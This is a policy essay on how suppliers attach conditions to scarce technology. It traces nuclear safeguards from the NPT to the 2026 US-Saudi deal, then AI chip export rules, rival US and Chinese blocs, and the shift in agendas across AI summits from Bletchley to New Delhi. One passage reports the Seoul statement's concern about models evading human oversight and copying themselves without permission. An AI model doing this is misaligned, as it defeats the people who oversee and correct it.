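Under the first two documents, inspectors monitored only particular items, so a country could put an imported reactor under safeguards and run a domestically built one without them. INFCIRC/153 closed this gap for countries that signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. Article III of the treaty requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material. It also forbids members to export nuclear material or specialised equipment to any country without nuclear weapons unless safeguards apply, so a condition that began in American contracts became a duty for other suppliers.

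This required Soviet support. The Soviet Union had resisted strong IAEA safeguards in the late 1950s, often alongside India, but began to support them in 1963. Historians usually attribute the change to its break with China, whose bomb programme it had helped until 1959, and its fear of a West German bomb. Neither reason has much to do with American technology. The Soviet Union made its own enriched uranium, so the United States had no supply to withhold from it.

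The Soviet Union's support is therefore good evidence that a rival adopted the American terms, but poor evidence that the American lead was the reason. The Soviet Union had itself proposed national inspections in 1947. The lead probably contributed a tested procedure and an existing agency, so the superpowers did not have to create them once their interests aligned. The treaty also exempted the superpowers' own facilities. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, did not announce until 1982 that his country would open some civil plants to inspectors.

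Countries with growing nuclear industries won softer rules. West Germany and Japan feared that inspectors might pass commercial secrets to competitors, so INFCIRC/153 limited routine inspections to agreed "strategic points" in each plant. This was far less than the access to all places that the Statute had promised, though the safeguards now covered more of each country.

### How buyers found other suppliers

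In the early 1970s the United States still supplied nearly all the enriched uranium that non-communist countries bought for power stations. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had agreed in 1970 to develop enrichment together, and their company, Urenco, used centrifuges that needed far less electricity than the American plants. The Soviet Union signed its first contract with a Western customer, France, in 1971. France then led a group that built another large plant. By the mid-1980s the American share of the non-communist market had dropped to about half.

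The United States sped this up in 1974, when the Atomic Energy Commission stopped accepting new orders because it had already promised all its capacity. This made customers nervous, and those who had relied on one supplier now had a commercial reason to pay for another.

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive, which it described as peaceful. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a reactor supplied by Canada that used heavy water from the United States. India had promised peaceful use but had not agreed to inspections. The test showed that such a pledge gave suppliers little protection if the two sides could interpret it differently.

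The United States responded by bringing together other suppliers, including France and the Soviet Union, in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Seven countries began meeting in London in 1975 and published common export guidelines in 1978. If every supplier asks for the same terms, a buyer gains nothing by shopping around, so the group can set conditions that no single member could. But one seller can undermine such an arrangement. Canada's talks to sell uranium to France had failed because Canada insisted on safeguards. In 1963 South Africa sold France a large amount without them, at a third of the price Canada had quoted.

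Congress also tightened the American terms by itself. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 made safeguards on all of a country's nuclear activities a condition of American exports. It also told the government to seek new terms in almost all its existing agreements. By then the customers had alternatives:

- Yugoslavia had bought an American reactor through the IAEA, which was the supplier only on paper. It sent a delegation of ministers and ambassadors to Vienna to protest against the new demands. The IAEA's director general raised the matter with the American vice-president, who could not change the law.
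- Euratom declined to accept the new terms for years. American presidents kept extending the old agreement until a replacement took effect in 1996.
- India refused safeguards on all its activities, so American fuel for its Tarapur power station stopped. France took over the supply in 1982.

Yugoslavia's experience suggests that the law could still constrain a small customer with an American reactor, but Euratom could wait and India could change suppliers.

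But the older safeguards at Tarapur survived the change of supplier. So did those at Pakistan's power reactor near Karachi, which at first ran on Canadian fuel. Once Pakistan could make the fuel itself, inspectors no longer had an independent count of how much went into the reactor. In 1981 the IAEA's director general told the board that he could not verify that no fuel was being diverted there or at a reactor in India. Pakistan argued that its agreement didn't provide for the extra measures he wanted. After pressure from other members, both countries accepted the measures in 1982.

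These are some of the best examples of terms outlasting the supply that had secured them. The obligation applied to the reactor, so it continued when the fuel came from somewhere else, and an international agency with no commercial interest could insist on it. If the United States or Canada had kept inspection as a purely bilateral right, a buyer could have claimed that its obligation ended when the supply did.

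In 1992, after inspectors had discovered Iraq's secret weapons programme, the Suppliers Group began to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities, as Congress had in 1978. This was a clear success for the American position. But in 2008 the group exempted India at the request of the United States, which wanted closer relations with India and whose firms hoped to sell reactors there. The exemption removed the main penalty India had faced for staying outside the treaty.

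The American reactor design remained the most common, but it needed enriched uranium, and by the early 2020s many of its users bought enrichment from Russia, which had more than 40 percent of the world's capacity. American power companies bought about a quarter of their enrichment there. Congress banned imports of Russian enriched uranium in 2024 but allowed exceptions until 2028.

### Whether peaceful help spread weapons

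India's test revived an objection to the bargain that the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, had made in 1954. He complained to the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that Atoms for Peace would spread stockpiles of weapon-grade material around the world. Dulles was doubtful until an adviser, Gerard Smith, explained that Molotov was right on the technical point. When the Soviets asked how the United States would prevent this, the best answer the Americans could give was that "ways could be found".

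The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann's *Atomic Assistance* (2012) makes the most thorough case for the objection, drawing on some 2,000 civil nuclear agreements from the second half of the twentieth century. Countries that received peaceful help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. He argues that the help trains engineers and makes a bomb cheaper and quicker to build, so leaders who later feel threatened are more tempted to try. On this view, safeguards can't control what people have learned, even if they account for the uranium.

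Brazil's experience supports this. West Germany agreed to supply it with a gas-jet process for enriching uranium. Fischer mentions reports that engineers who had learned to handle uranium hexafluoride, the corrosive gas used in most enrichment methods, applied that knowledge to centrifuges in a separate programme without safeguards. Brazil later gave up its plans for a weapon. According to reports that emerged in 1995, Iraq planned during the Gulf War to take the French and Soviet reactor fuel that the IAEA was inspecting and make a single bomb from it before the inspectors' next visit.

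One reply is that countries that already want a bomb have a strong reason to seek civil nuclear help, so the help may reflect that aim rather than cause it. Fuhrmann tries to allow for this statistically, but intentions are hard to observe. Matthew Kroenig, another political scientist, argues that the danger comes mainly from sensitive help, such as with enrichment or reprocessing plants, and much less from ordinary reactors.

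Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) offers a different reply. Miller accepts that a power programme gives a country more technical ability, but argues that it also draws more attention from inspectors and intelligence agencies and lets other countries cut off its fuel supply as a sanction. He found that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. Both his finding and Fuhrmann's could be correct, because Miller studied power programmes while Fuhrmann studied agreements, many of which never led to a power station.

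American policy should be judged against a world in which other suppliers sold reactors without American competition. After the Suez crisis of 1956, France began helping Israel with a reactor and reprocessing technology, without international inspection, and these became the basis of Israel's weapons programme. This makes Hall's argument for staying in the market look reasonable, but it doesn't justify supplying everything a buyer asked for. Kroenig's distinction suggests that withholding enrichment and reprocessing would have removed much of the risk with a modest loss of sales.

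Fuhrmann's argument also implies that when a leader uses conditional supply, the training that attracts buyers lets them do without the leader sooner. The leader therefore has to turn its contracts into general rules while buyers still need it, as the United States did between 1954 and 1970.

### From the Emirates to Saudi Arabia

The United States now has 26 cooperation agreements covering 50 countries, according to Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Two Senate Democrats push last-ditch effort to block Saudi nuclear deal* (2026). The strictest well-known example is the 2009 agreement in which the United Arab Emirates (UAE) gave up both enrichment and reprocessing. Later that year the UAE ordered its reactors from South Korea. It could have bought from several countries, so it probably accepted the American terms more to reassure its neighbours and Washington than because it needed the technology.

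Saudi Arabia held out for looser terms. The 30-year agreement it signed with the United States on 22 July 2026 would allow the sale of American reactors worth tens of billions of dollars. It doesn't prohibit enrichment. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) explains that enrichment in the kingdom would depend on a two-year joint study of whether it makes commercial sense. The Cato Institute's *Three Problems with the US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) says enrichment would at first be capped below 5 percent, but the cap could rise to 20 percent after further review.

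The agreement also omits the Additional Protocol. It substitutes a bilateral arrangement that, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026), seems to cover only sites where the two countries work together. The association campaigns against the agreement, but AGSI describes the arrangement in much the same way. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, has said the inspection provisions are satisfactory. Saudi Arabia would still have its ordinary safeguards agreement with the IAEA, but inspectors would be less likely to find an undeclared plant. That matters because the Saudi crown prince has said his country would build a bomb if Iran did.

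Saudi Arabia has long said that it could turn to China or Russia if it didn't reach an agreement with the United States, as Cyprus Mail's *US says it reaches nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports. Secretary of State Marco Rubio defends the agreement by saying it keeps those countries out, which is almost exactly Hall's argument from the 1950s. Other sellers weakened the American position, but they can't be the whole explanation, since the UAE could also buy elsewhere. Saudi Arabia wanted to keep the option of enriching uranium, and the Trump administration was willing to accept less than the Biden administration, whose plan had included the Additional Protocol.

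President Trump sent the Saudi civilian nuclear agreement to Congress on 24 August. In early December the Senate was preparing to vote on a resolution to block it. WPXI's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote* reports that aides from both parties expected a close vote but doubted that Congress could override a veto. The agreement could take effect in mid-December, after the two governments exchanged diplomatic letters, unless both houses voted against it. Trump has insisted that Saudi Arabia must first establish relations with Israel, a condition that isn't in the agreement's text.

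If the agreement takes effect, the UAE can ask the United States to reopen the UAE's own agreement. In 2009 the United States promised that the UAE's terms would be no less favourable than those of any other Middle Eastern country without nuclear weapons.

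## Conditions attached to AI chips, and the American and Chinese blocs

An AI company can't enforce conditions on a published model the way the United States did with reactor fuel. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, fit in files that anyone can copy, and the developer can't take them back once they are public. Training methods also spread, because researchers publish them and change jobs. A government that wants to set conditions on AI therefore needs something harder to copy, and advanced chips are the obvious candidate.

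Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan produces about 90 percent of them, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the lithography machines needed to make them. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) estimates that the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the supply chain. The chips also have to be shipped, so a government can require the seller to apply for a licence and refuse it if the buyer seems untrustworthy.

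But chips give a supplier less power over the buyer after the sale than reactor fuel does. A power station eventually stops without new fuel, whereas a chip works for years even if its owner breaks the conditions, and the supplier can usually withhold only future chips. O'Keefe mentions mechanisms built into the chip that could block certain uses, but describes them as more speculative.

### What Chips for Peace would ask of buyers

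O'Keefe, who previously worked at OpenAI, took the name from Atoms for Peace. His proposal is an agreement that most countries could join if they made three commitments:

- They would regulate the most capable AI models on their territory according to common safety standards, and monitor the companies that use the most computing power.
- Countries that gain most from AI would share the benefits with the others, for example through subsidised access to models, computing capacity or cash.
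- All members would help to keep high-risk models, and the hardware needed to build them, away from non-members.

An international organisation would set the standards, and each member would write them into its own law. The organisation's experts and other members would check compliance. A country that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to the chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) has a similar plan, in which a country could not import advanced chips until an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI.

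O'Keefe acknowledges several weaknesses. Most AI chips are used for harmless work, unlike highly enriched uranium, so withholding them does more damage to ordinary users. Nobody knows yet whether inspectors could check, at an acceptable cost, how a country uses its chips. A member might also collect its share of the benefits and then leave. If China succeeds in building its own chip industry, he expects the agreement to be seriously weakened unless China joins.

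### What Washington has asked for instead

In its diffusion rule of January 2025, the Biden administration used chips to get buyers to accept conditions, though not O'Keefe's. Eighteen destinations, mostly close allies, could import as many advanced chips as they wanted. China and other countries under American arms embargoes could import none, and every other country had a cap. According to Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work*, the cap was equivalent to nearly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2027.

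A company from a capped country could get a much larger allowance if it passed American vetting. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed told clients in *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) that a certified company could get more than six times the computing power otherwise available to its whole country. To be certified, clients would have to strengthen their compliance programmes and reassess their business with embargoed countries. The cap was therefore partly a way to make vetting attractive.

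The Trump administration announced in May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the AI diffusion rule. It kept the older controls on China, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains. No buyer ever had to accept the new terms, so we can't learn from the rule whether they would have worked.

That July, President Trump ordered a programme to promote American AI exports. Groups of companies would offer foreign buyers a package of chips, data-centre equipment, models, security measures and applications, and the government would help with finance and diplomacy. Sellers still had to follow export controls. The same month, CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended building secure data centres with Saudi Arabia and the UAE, with safeguards to stop either country from overtaking the United States in computing power.

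In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains, from minerals to finished models. Its members sign a non-binding declaration. They aim to protect sensitive technologies, invest together and depend less on suppliers that could coerce them, according to Evertiq's *US launches “Pax Silica” initiative to secure global AI supply chains* (2026). KBS World's *Pax Silica* reports that the Netherlands and the UAE attended the first summit without signing. Both signed later.

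On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine of these partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces. They agreed to protect technologies whose theft would give an adversary a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, along with the ports, power supplies and networks that the AI industry needs. The declaration plans five working groups, on subjects such as AI adoption and supply-chain security, but sets no penalties.

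Since September 2026, American officials have written "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in such documents because Trump thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. They don't mean a system far beyond human ability, as AI researchers usually do. Some partners evidently had reservations, since a footnote to the declaration allows them to read "super intelligence" as "artificial intelligence".

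### The chip rule of November 2026

A day after the declaration, the Commerce Department released a legally binding rule. Chinese companies could not buy the best American chips but could rent time on them in other countries. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will give companies from China or another embargoed country more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

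Suppose a Malaysian data centre has 10,000 H100s and rents 900 of them to a Chinese company. The data centre now needs a licence because 900 is above the new limit of 750, even if it bought the chips years ago. An earlier rule required a licence when such a company was the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power, but this customer has only 9 percent. Splitting the 900 chips between two linked sites doesn't avoid the new requirement, because the department adds them together.

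National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that data centres already providing this much access must get a licence within 90 days of the rule taking effect. Suppliers must also check who the data centre's customers are and, if the data centre won't give them enough information, resolve the matter before shipping. Chips keep working after they are sold, and the rule partly makes up for this because the department now claims some authority over how their owners use them.

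A court may reject that claim. The department had previously advised that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules, as the law firm WilmerHale notes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The department had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed it.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk of smuggling. Recipients with American headquarters or an American parent company are exempt if the supplier reports the sales every month. Singapore had joined the American group by signing the San Francisco Declaration the day before, but this did not protect it from the requirement.

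Some evidence suggests that buyers are already adjusting. Shortly before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. An inspector would want such records, but Malaysia may also want them for its own reasons, since its power grid has to supply the data centres.

The table below sorts the conditions by purpose. Security terms control who gets the technology, commercial terms concern trade and investment, and safety terms concern how developers test and restrict their models.

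| Measure | Security terms | Commercial terms | Safety terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace (proposal) | Protect models from theft and deny high-risk ones to non-members | Share the benefits of AI | Common standards for the most capable models, with outside checks |
| Diffusion rule | National caps, vetting of data-centre companies, controls on exporting model weights | Exemption from the caps for vetted companies such as Amazon and Microsoft | None |
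| AI exports programme | Follow export controls and include security measures | Buy an American package, possibly with government finance | None |
| Pax Silica | Protect sensitive technologies | Invest together and oppose unfair trade practices | None |
| San Francisco Declaration | Prevent theft and hostile control of technology and infrastructure | Keep competition fair and coordinate against economic coercion | None, though a working group on "security and resilience" could add some |
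| November 2026 chip rule | Licences and customer checks | Easier terms for American companies in five countries | None |

Washington has used chips mainly to control where computing power goes. It hasn't asked buyers to test models for dangerous abilities, the main condition O'Keefe wanted. This doesn't prove that buyers would have refused. Most of them run models developed by American or Chinese companies, so a testing requirement for buyers wouldn't reach most of the developers that matter. The nuclear conditions were better targeted, because the buyer was the one who might have turned reactor fuel into a bomb.

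### What China offers

In July 2026 China set up its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement. The Astana Times' *Why Kazakhstan’s WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (2026) lists Brazil, Egypt, Indonesia, Laos, Pakistan, Qatar, Russia and Kazakhstan among the signatories. WAICO's stated aims include narrowing the digital divide between countries and developing common approaches to AI governance.

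Most of the members are low- or middle-income countries, and no G7 or European Union country joined, according to a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cited in the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026). President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years and cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. China also offers its open-weight models and help with infrastructure.

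According to Exame, the CSIS study finds that China offers other countries a role in making the rules, while the United States offers capital, infrastructure and a place in its supply chains. CSIS thinks this could give Beijing an institutional advantage. That seems plausible for countries previously left out of rule-making. But a founding agreement is weak evidence of influence until its members adopt a rule that some of them didn't want. Also, none of the rich countries that could develop competing AI rules has joined.

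China also has less to withhold from members than the United States does. A government that has downloaded an open-weight model can leave WAICO and keep the model. Beijing is considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models, according to the Reuters report *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, carried by The Straits Times. Such limits would give Beijing more to bargain with but make its offer less attractive.

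### Kazakhstan joins both

Kazakh minister Zhaslan Madiyev signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington on 25 June 2026 and the WAICO agreement three weeks later. He expected Pax Silica to bring investment, technology transfer and help with industries such as semiconductors and mineral processing, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan joins U.S.-led Pax Silica initiative*. The government wanted to help shape international AI standards through WAICO, and it offered to host the organisation's first meeting.

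In August, Reuters saw a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of a related American statement on AI. In the draft, the department warned that membership of Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The draft didn't name China, but an American official told Reuters that countries would have to choose. Reuters couldn't determine when the department would send the letter or whether it would change the text first.

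In October, RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* (2026) still described Kazakhstan as a member of both Pax Silica and WAICO, and as the only one of Pax Silica's 25 signatories to belong to both. But The Astana Times lists Qatar among WAICO's founders, and Qatar signed the San Francisco Declaration as a Pax Silica participant. If both lists are right, the United States accepted a second country that belongs to both into a closer group in November, three months after the draft letter.

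Washington has limited means of making Kazakhstan choose between the American and Chinese blocs, because it wants the country's critical minerals and because Kazakhstan would lose mostly benefits it has not yet received if it had to leave Pax Silica. Those benefits have become less certain. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump said on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he carries this out, the United States will have trouble delivering the infrastructure that makes its group attractive.

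### What Trump and Xi agreed

The two leaders discussed AI in Washington in September 2026 and in Shenzhen in November. In September they set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. By mid-November the channel was not yet working, and the two sides were relying on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA (2026).

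The White House also said they had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports. The Chinese foreign ministry was more reserved, saying that it respected the American wording and that everyone could discuss the question further, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Beijing did not clearly adopt the American term, even though the change of name would have required almost no concession.

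In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the agreement the next day. The Chinese state news agency, quoted in *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (Rediff, 2026), reported that Xi had called for AI to remain under human control. Trump then said the two countries would create "joint guardrails", but did not say what these would contain or when they would apply.

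Trump estimated in September that the United States was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and said he didn't want to open up American technology to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A lead of that size has not brought visible Chinese concessions on AI. Both governments have their own good reasons to want an incident channel and human control of weapons, and neither agreement requires them to change much. CSIS notes that neither country has an established way to verify the other's claims about its models.

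China can also use export controls as leverage. It announced new controls on rare earths in early October 2025. Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China* reports that China suspended them in a deal at the end of that month. In exchange, the United States delayed for a year a rule that would have extended its export restrictions on technology to affiliates of blacklisted Chinese companies.

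But China could not prevent further restrictions. Washington released the chip rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi still met Trump. The United States seems able to keep some chips from China, but not to make China accept rules in return for them.

### Why China has ordered few H200s

Chinese companies can buy Nvidia's H200, which is older and less powerful than its best chip, with a licence. In December 2025, Trump said Nvidia could sell it to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 percent of the proceeds. On 20 November 2026, Bessent said there had been "a paucity of orders" because China was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). He gave no figures, and he favours tighter controls.

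If he is right, China is turning down a better product. That may be sensible. Suppose an American chip is worth 100 to a Chinese company and a Chinese chip at the same price is worth 60. The company would accept American conditions that cost it up to 40. But it also sees a one-in-four chance that Washington will cut off further supplies, which would cost it 80 in delays and rewritten software. The expected loss is 20, so it will now accept conditions costing only

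100 − 60 − 20 = 20

If the Chinese chip improves until it is worth 85, the sum is −5, and the company buys the Chinese chip even if the American one comes with no conditions. A supplier can therefore lose its leverage while its product is still clearly better, and sooner if it has a record of stopping sales. Beijing has also pressed companies to buy Chinese chips, which has the same effect as making the American ones more expensive.

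The United States has tried to keep Chinese chips from becoming an alternative to American ones outside China. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world "risks violating" American export rules. The warning could discourage a bank in Jakarta that needs American suppliers, but it has much less effect on a company in China that can't get the best American chips anyway.

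Orders may also have been low because Chinese companies that could rent Nvidia's best chips in Malaysia had little reason to buy H200s, even if they thought the Chinese alternatives were poor. The November rule is meant to make such renting much harder. If Chinese companies start ordering H200s in large numbers once it takes effect, they were probably still dependent on American chips. If they don't, Trump's explanation that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves" will look stronger.

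## How the AI safety agenda set at Bletchley changed at later summits

Britain has no advanced chips to withhold, and its market is far smaller than America's, China's or the European Union's. Yet by hosting talks at Bletchley in November 2023, it persuaded 27 other countries, including the United States and China, to join it in warning that AI could cause catastrophic harm. The case helps to show what a country can achieve by convening talks, even if it doesn't lead in the technology.

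The test is imperfect. Google DeepMind, a leading AI developer, is based in London, although an American company owns it. The Biden administration also helped by issuing an order on AI two days before the summit and announcing an American safety institute during it. A summit on the most advanced models would have had much less influence without the United States, which built most of them.

### What a host decides

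A standing body such as ISO has rules on who may attend and how a draft moves forward. The host of a one-off summit makes most of these decisions itself:

- It draws up the invitation list, which determines who will be there to object.
- It picks the subject and the name of the meeting.
- Its officials write the draft declaration and decide how to respond to other governments' comments.
- It can set up or pay for bodies that continue the work afterwards.

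Companies and campaigners also attend these meetings, but Natorski (2025) concludes in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that states still have the decisive say in setting the agenda, negotiating, and carrying out agreements.

Summit declarations aren't binding, so a government loses little whether it signs or refuses. A host therefore can't put much pressure on guests who dislike the draft, but it has a lot of freedom to choose the subject. Suppose a host invites 30 governments, of which 10 worry most about dangerous models and 20 most want cheaper access to AI. A mild declaration on dangerous models could get all 30 signatures, and a year later a different host could get the same 30 for a declaration on access. A long list of signatures is thus weak evidence that the guests cared about the subject.

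### A narrow subject and two guest lists

Britain kept the summit's subject narrow. The purpose was to identify next steps for the safe development of "frontier AI", according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) uses that term mainly for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. The signatories saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, from such models. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about models that people might fail to control.

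The commitments made at Bletchley were much weaker than the warning might suggest. Countries agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies, which could differ according to national circumstances. No country agreed to test a model or withhold one from release.

China signed the general warning on the first day but was not on the participant list for the next day's session on safety testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the leaders of ten countries and the European Union, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Separate guest lists let Britain get China's signature and still discuss testing among friendly governments.

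Britain also prepared the follow-up to Bletchley. Ministers told the UK Parliament that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would lead a report on the state of the science, and that Britain had launched the world's first AI safety institute. The UK government (2023) announced that South Korea and France would host the next summits. This kept the series going but left both countries as free to set the agenda as Britain had been.

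### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

South Korea hosted the next summit in May 2024, with Britain as co-chair. The summit made innovation and inclusivity goals equal in rank to safety. The leaders' declaration came from the ten countries and the European Union that had attended Bletchley's second day. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed a longer statement. China, which had signed the Bletchley declaration, did not sign this statement.

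The ministers at Seoul were more specific about the dangers than the Bletchley signatories. Their statement, included in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024), describes models that could help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, or that could evade human oversight and copy themselves without permission. The ministers planned to work out when such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the summit in France. Sixteen AI companies made separate safety commitments at Seoul.

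France named its February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit and invited India to co-chair it. The summit's statement is mainly about access to AI, jobs, energy use and market concentration (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). Its signatories praised the earlier summits' work on safety and promised to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity". They did not mention the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose by then.

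China signed the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain refused, ThePrint reports. Britain, which had started the summit series, and the United States, which led in the technology, gave almost opposite reasons. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal well enough with national security, though critics suspected it of following Washington. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned against excessive regulation.

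The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 was the fourth in the series and the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). India organised it around "People, Planet and Progress". The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes this as a move from frontier risks and safety guardrails towards development and practical uses. The United States and Britain signed the declaration this time, as did China and Russia.

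The texts changed as follows. The Seoul column covers the ministers' statement, and the lengths leave out the lists of signatories.

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | AI Safety Summit | AI Seoul Summit | AI Action Summit | AI Impact Summit |
| Length | About 1,100 words | About 1,500 words | About 800 words | About 800 words |
| Original signatories | 28 countries and the EU | 27 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund |
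| United States, Britain and China | All three signed | China did not sign | Only China signed | All three signed |
| Catastrophic risk | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "Severe risks" from weapons and loss of oversight | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Commitment that can be checked | Meet again in 2024 | Aim to propose risk thresholds before Paris | None on frontier risk | None |

The word "risk" appears 18 times in the Bletchley declaration, once in the Paris statement, and not at all in the New Delhi text, which also never uses "safe" or "safety". "Voluntary" appears ten times in the New Delhi text but never in the Bletchley declaration. The earlier promises were no more binding, but the New Delhi drafters took much more care to make clear that theirs were voluntary.

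The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 signatory countries. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later put the total at 91 countries and organisations. The embassy's list includes 26 of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley, all except Nigeria and Turkey. Nearly all the same governments thus signed both a warning of catastrophe and a text that never mentions risk. They were probably willing to sign any reasonable text that the host put in front of them, since it is unlikely that they had all stopped worrying in 27 months.

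The timing of the drafts also suggests that much depends on preparation before the summits. A Paris text reached European governments on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit, according to the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The New Delhi draft, in the Council's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), dates from eight days before that summit opened. It matches the final declaration almost word for word, with blanks for the number and names of the signatories, so leaders had practically nothing left to negotiate when they arrived. But the draft was marked "revised", so India may already have made concessions.

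### Why the subject changed

Interest in safety began to fade before President Trump returned to office. A month before the American election of 2024, Raluca Csernatoni of Carnegie Europe, a think tank in Brussels, observed that France was already playing down safety in favour of economic growth. In *The AI Governance Arms Race*, Csernatoni (2024) expected the Paris summit to suit business better than earlier summits had. Trump's return does help to explain why the United States refused to sign in Paris.

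American preferences may have affected the New Delhi summit more. India had co-chaired a summit whose statement Washington rejected, and had good reason to avoid a repeat. Its own declaration uses "secure" AI where earlier texts had "safe" AI, and supports "industry-led voluntary measures". An administration hostile to regulation could easily accept this wording. But without the earlier drafts, we can't tell whether Washington asked for it or India guessed what Washington would sign.

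The wider guest list is another possible cause. Three African countries signed at Bletchley and 12 at New Delhi. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) studied 35 speeches and statements on AI by African governments and the African Union, as well as the AI strategies of 13 countries and the African Union. They rated the emphasis on development as high in every strategy, but the attention to safety as low in six of the 13 countries. When governments discussed safety, they mostly meant disinformation, privacy, bias and lost jobs, and said little about the most advanced models.

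This suggests that many of the new guests would have preferred India's choice of subject to Britain's. It doesn't show that they caused the change, because Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had signed at Bletchley. African governments also differ from one another. Iluobe and Selvan rate Morocco's and Nigeria's strategies high on safety, and Morocco has gone furthest in stressing the risks of advanced AI. The study measures what governments emphasise in public documents, which may differ from what they would accept in a negotiation.

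Competition between countries probably did more to change what hosts wanted. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, describes a general shift from restraint to investment. France and Germany lobbied to weaken the EU's rules for large models, and Britain put growth ahead of the AI regulation its new government had promised. Countries without leading developers feared losing access to the technology, so they were less interested in strict rules. Such a government would rather use a summit to attract investment from AI companies than to warn about the risks of their products.

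The lack of progress on enforcement also made safety a less attractive subject. Csernatoni wants summits to lead to binding agreements and thinks voluntary ones let companies pick which guidelines to follow. Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that better summits could produce binding agreements. They think the United States has no reason to restrict its own industry by treaty when it could do so by domestic law, and that China won't let outsiders examine its companies' model weights and training. A new subject gave hosts something to announce, whereas staying with frontier risk would have meant reopening this dispute or repeating the previous declaration.

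The choice of host seems to best explain the direction of the change, and competition explains why successive hosts made similar choices. France and India produced very different texts once they were in charge, which shows that Britain had influence in 2023, but that influence lasted only 15 months. A summit host can drop its predecessor's subject without giving a reason, unlike an engineer who wants to replace part of 5G, and no equipment depends on the old declaration.

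### What outlived the declarations

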